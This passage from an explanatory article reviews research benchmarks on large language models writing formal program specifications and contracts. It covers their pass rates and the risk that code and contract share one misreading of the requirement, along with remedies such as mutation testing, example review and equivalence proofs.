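*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores on 164 short programming exercises, using Rocq, a system for writing computer-checked proofs. A specification passed if a model could prove that it accepted all the correct examples and couldn't prove that it accepted any of ten incorrect ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 28% of its specifications passing, compared with 15% for GPT-5 and 1% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

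The result partly measures Gemini's ability to prove specifications, because Gemini was also the prover. It could complete the proofs for only 30% of the specifications that experts had written for the same exercises, so its own specifications may have been nearly as good as theirs. Invalid Rocq code also ruled out 36 of Gemini's 164 attempts before any proof began.

No specification that accepted all the correct examples was found to accept an incorrect one. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that a specification that accepts many correct examples is usually precise. But the exercises were simple, and a language model first judged whether each incorrect example needed a proof attempt, so some weak specifications could have gone undetected. Weak specifications were common on the contest problems, where competitors had supplied the incorrect examples.

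Two other benchmarks use Lean, another proof system. In CLEVER, a model must write a specification and a program, and prove that the specification is equivalent to one written by an expert. According to Yang and colleagues, models have an end-to-end success rate of 0.621% on CLEVER, and it is often unclear whether a failure comes from the specification, the program or a proof. Verina tests the writing of code, specifications and proofs separately, but still needs expert specifications for comparison.

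### When code and contract share a mistake

Suppose someone asks a model to "remove the duplicates" from (1, 2, 2, 3), meaning that one 2 should stay. The model misinterprets the request and writes a program that removes every number that occurs more than once, so it returns (1, 3). If the same model also writes the contract, the contract may require exactly that behaviour. The contract is then neither vacuous nor weak, and the verifier can prove that the program meets it.

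The nearest evidence on this problem comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*. They gave models a written requirement and a C program that might be wrong, and asked for a contract that followed the requirement. The benchmark had 500 correct programs and 903 faulty ones, all originally by people. For a faulty program, a good contract should make the proof fail. These are the results for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models:

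| GPT-5.5's contract | Verifier's verdict | Faulty programs |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the requirement | rejects the program | 235 |
| Wrong in some other way | rejects the program | 156 |
| Follows the faulty program | accepts the program | 27 |
| Too weak to expose the fault | accepts the program | 6 |
| Too complex or unclear to classify | mostly rejects the program | 303 |
| Invalid syntax | none | 176 |

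Only 26% of the contracts were clearly right. The model rarely wrote a contract that accepted a faulty program, and those it did write usually copied the program's fault. People who read 150 contracts from the three models found the same pattern, with 48 that followed the faulty program and 27 that were too weak. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so these results may understate what the models can do.

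The danger is probably greater when the model also wrote the program. A model reading someone else's faulty code may detect that the code conflicts with the requirement. But if the model misread the requirement when writing the code, it may well misread it again when writing the specification.

Repeated revision can make a contract worse, because a failed proof doesn't show whether the program or the contract is wrong. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's share of correct contracts peaked after one round of repair and then fell. The drop was small, and the other two models had more correct contracts after repair than before.

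Rejection wasn't informative either, since the verifier also rejected most of the correct programs. Wang and colleagues compared the method with HoarePrompt, which has a model reason about a program in ordinary language and then judge whether it meets the requirement. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on correct and faulty programs. With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt scored 0.91 and the formal contracts 0.26. The contracts' score is below the 0.5 expected from guessing because it counts the rejection of a faulty program as a mistake unless the contract was also right. If we count only the verdicts, the verifier accepted 126 of the 500 correct programs and 33 of the 903 faulty ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.61, which is still well below HoarePrompt's.

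### Remedies

Artificial faults, which EvoSpex uses to guide its search, also help language models. *Spec-Harness* gave three coding agents a tool that reported soundness and completeness based on correct runs and altered outputs. The final scores came from tests the agents never saw. The table gives the percentage of tasks with an accepted contract whose postcondition scored at least 75% on both measures.

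| Agent | SpecGenBench, without and with the tool | Second benchmark, without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol | 60, 75 | 25, 41 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52, 62 | 23, 28 |
| VeriAct with GPT-6.1 Sol | 57, 63 | 25, 28 |

Codex's gains were statistically significant on both benchmarks, and Claude Code's gain was significant on SpecGenBench. But stronger contracts are harder to prove, and on the second benchmark the share of Claude Code's contracts that the verifier accepted fell from 68% to 45%.

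Testing a specification against altered programs (mutants) instead of altered outputs can give a misleading count of how many it catches. The existing benchmark FormalBench counts a mutant as caught whenever its proof fails. In a sample of 55 contracts, only 27% of these catches happened because the postcondition ruled out the mutant's behaviour. The rest were timeouts and other failed proofs. Even so, FormalBench's score agreed with human ratings of completeness better than the new measure did on the same contracts.

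Artificial faults can't correct a misunderstanding if the "correct" outputs come from a program based on the same misunderstanding. Correcting it requires someone who understood the task independently. Competitors' hacks are useful for this reason, and they exposed errors that the official tests missed. Asking the model to check its own work is less reliable. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged 191 of its own incorrect specifications, it approved 49 (26%). Agarwal and colleagues didn't report results for a different judge, so some of these errors may simply have been hard to spot.

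A person can also review examples instead of formulas. In the "duplicates" case, seeing that (1, 2, 2, 3) becomes (1, 3) would reveal the misunderstanding at once, and distinguishing queries could find such examples automatically. Some indirect evidence from the *Spec-Harness* study suggests that examples are easier to judge. Two raters worked separately before comparing notes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.94 on single cases and 0.75 on whether a whole specification was adequate. However, it was also 0.93 on completeness, and agreement doesn't guarantee that either rater was right.

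The most thorough check is a proof that two specifications are equivalent. Suppose that a second author describes `abs` like this:

```
(x >= 0 and result == x) or (x < 0 and result == -x)
```

A prover can show that this specification permits the same behaviour as `result >= 0 and (result == x or result == -x)`. If one author had forgotten `result >= 0`, the proof would fail, and a solver could produce a counterexample, such as input −2 with output −2, for a person to judge. CLEVER's low success rate suggests that such proofs were very hard for the models tested on it, even for short programs.

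VeriEquivBench, a benchmark of 2,389 problems in Dafny, requires a proof that the model's code and specification are equivalent, so it doesn't need a second specification. The partial contract for sorting would fail this test because it permits outputs that the code never produces. The program that removes too many numbers would pass with its matching contract, because the contract describes the program's wrong behaviour exactly.
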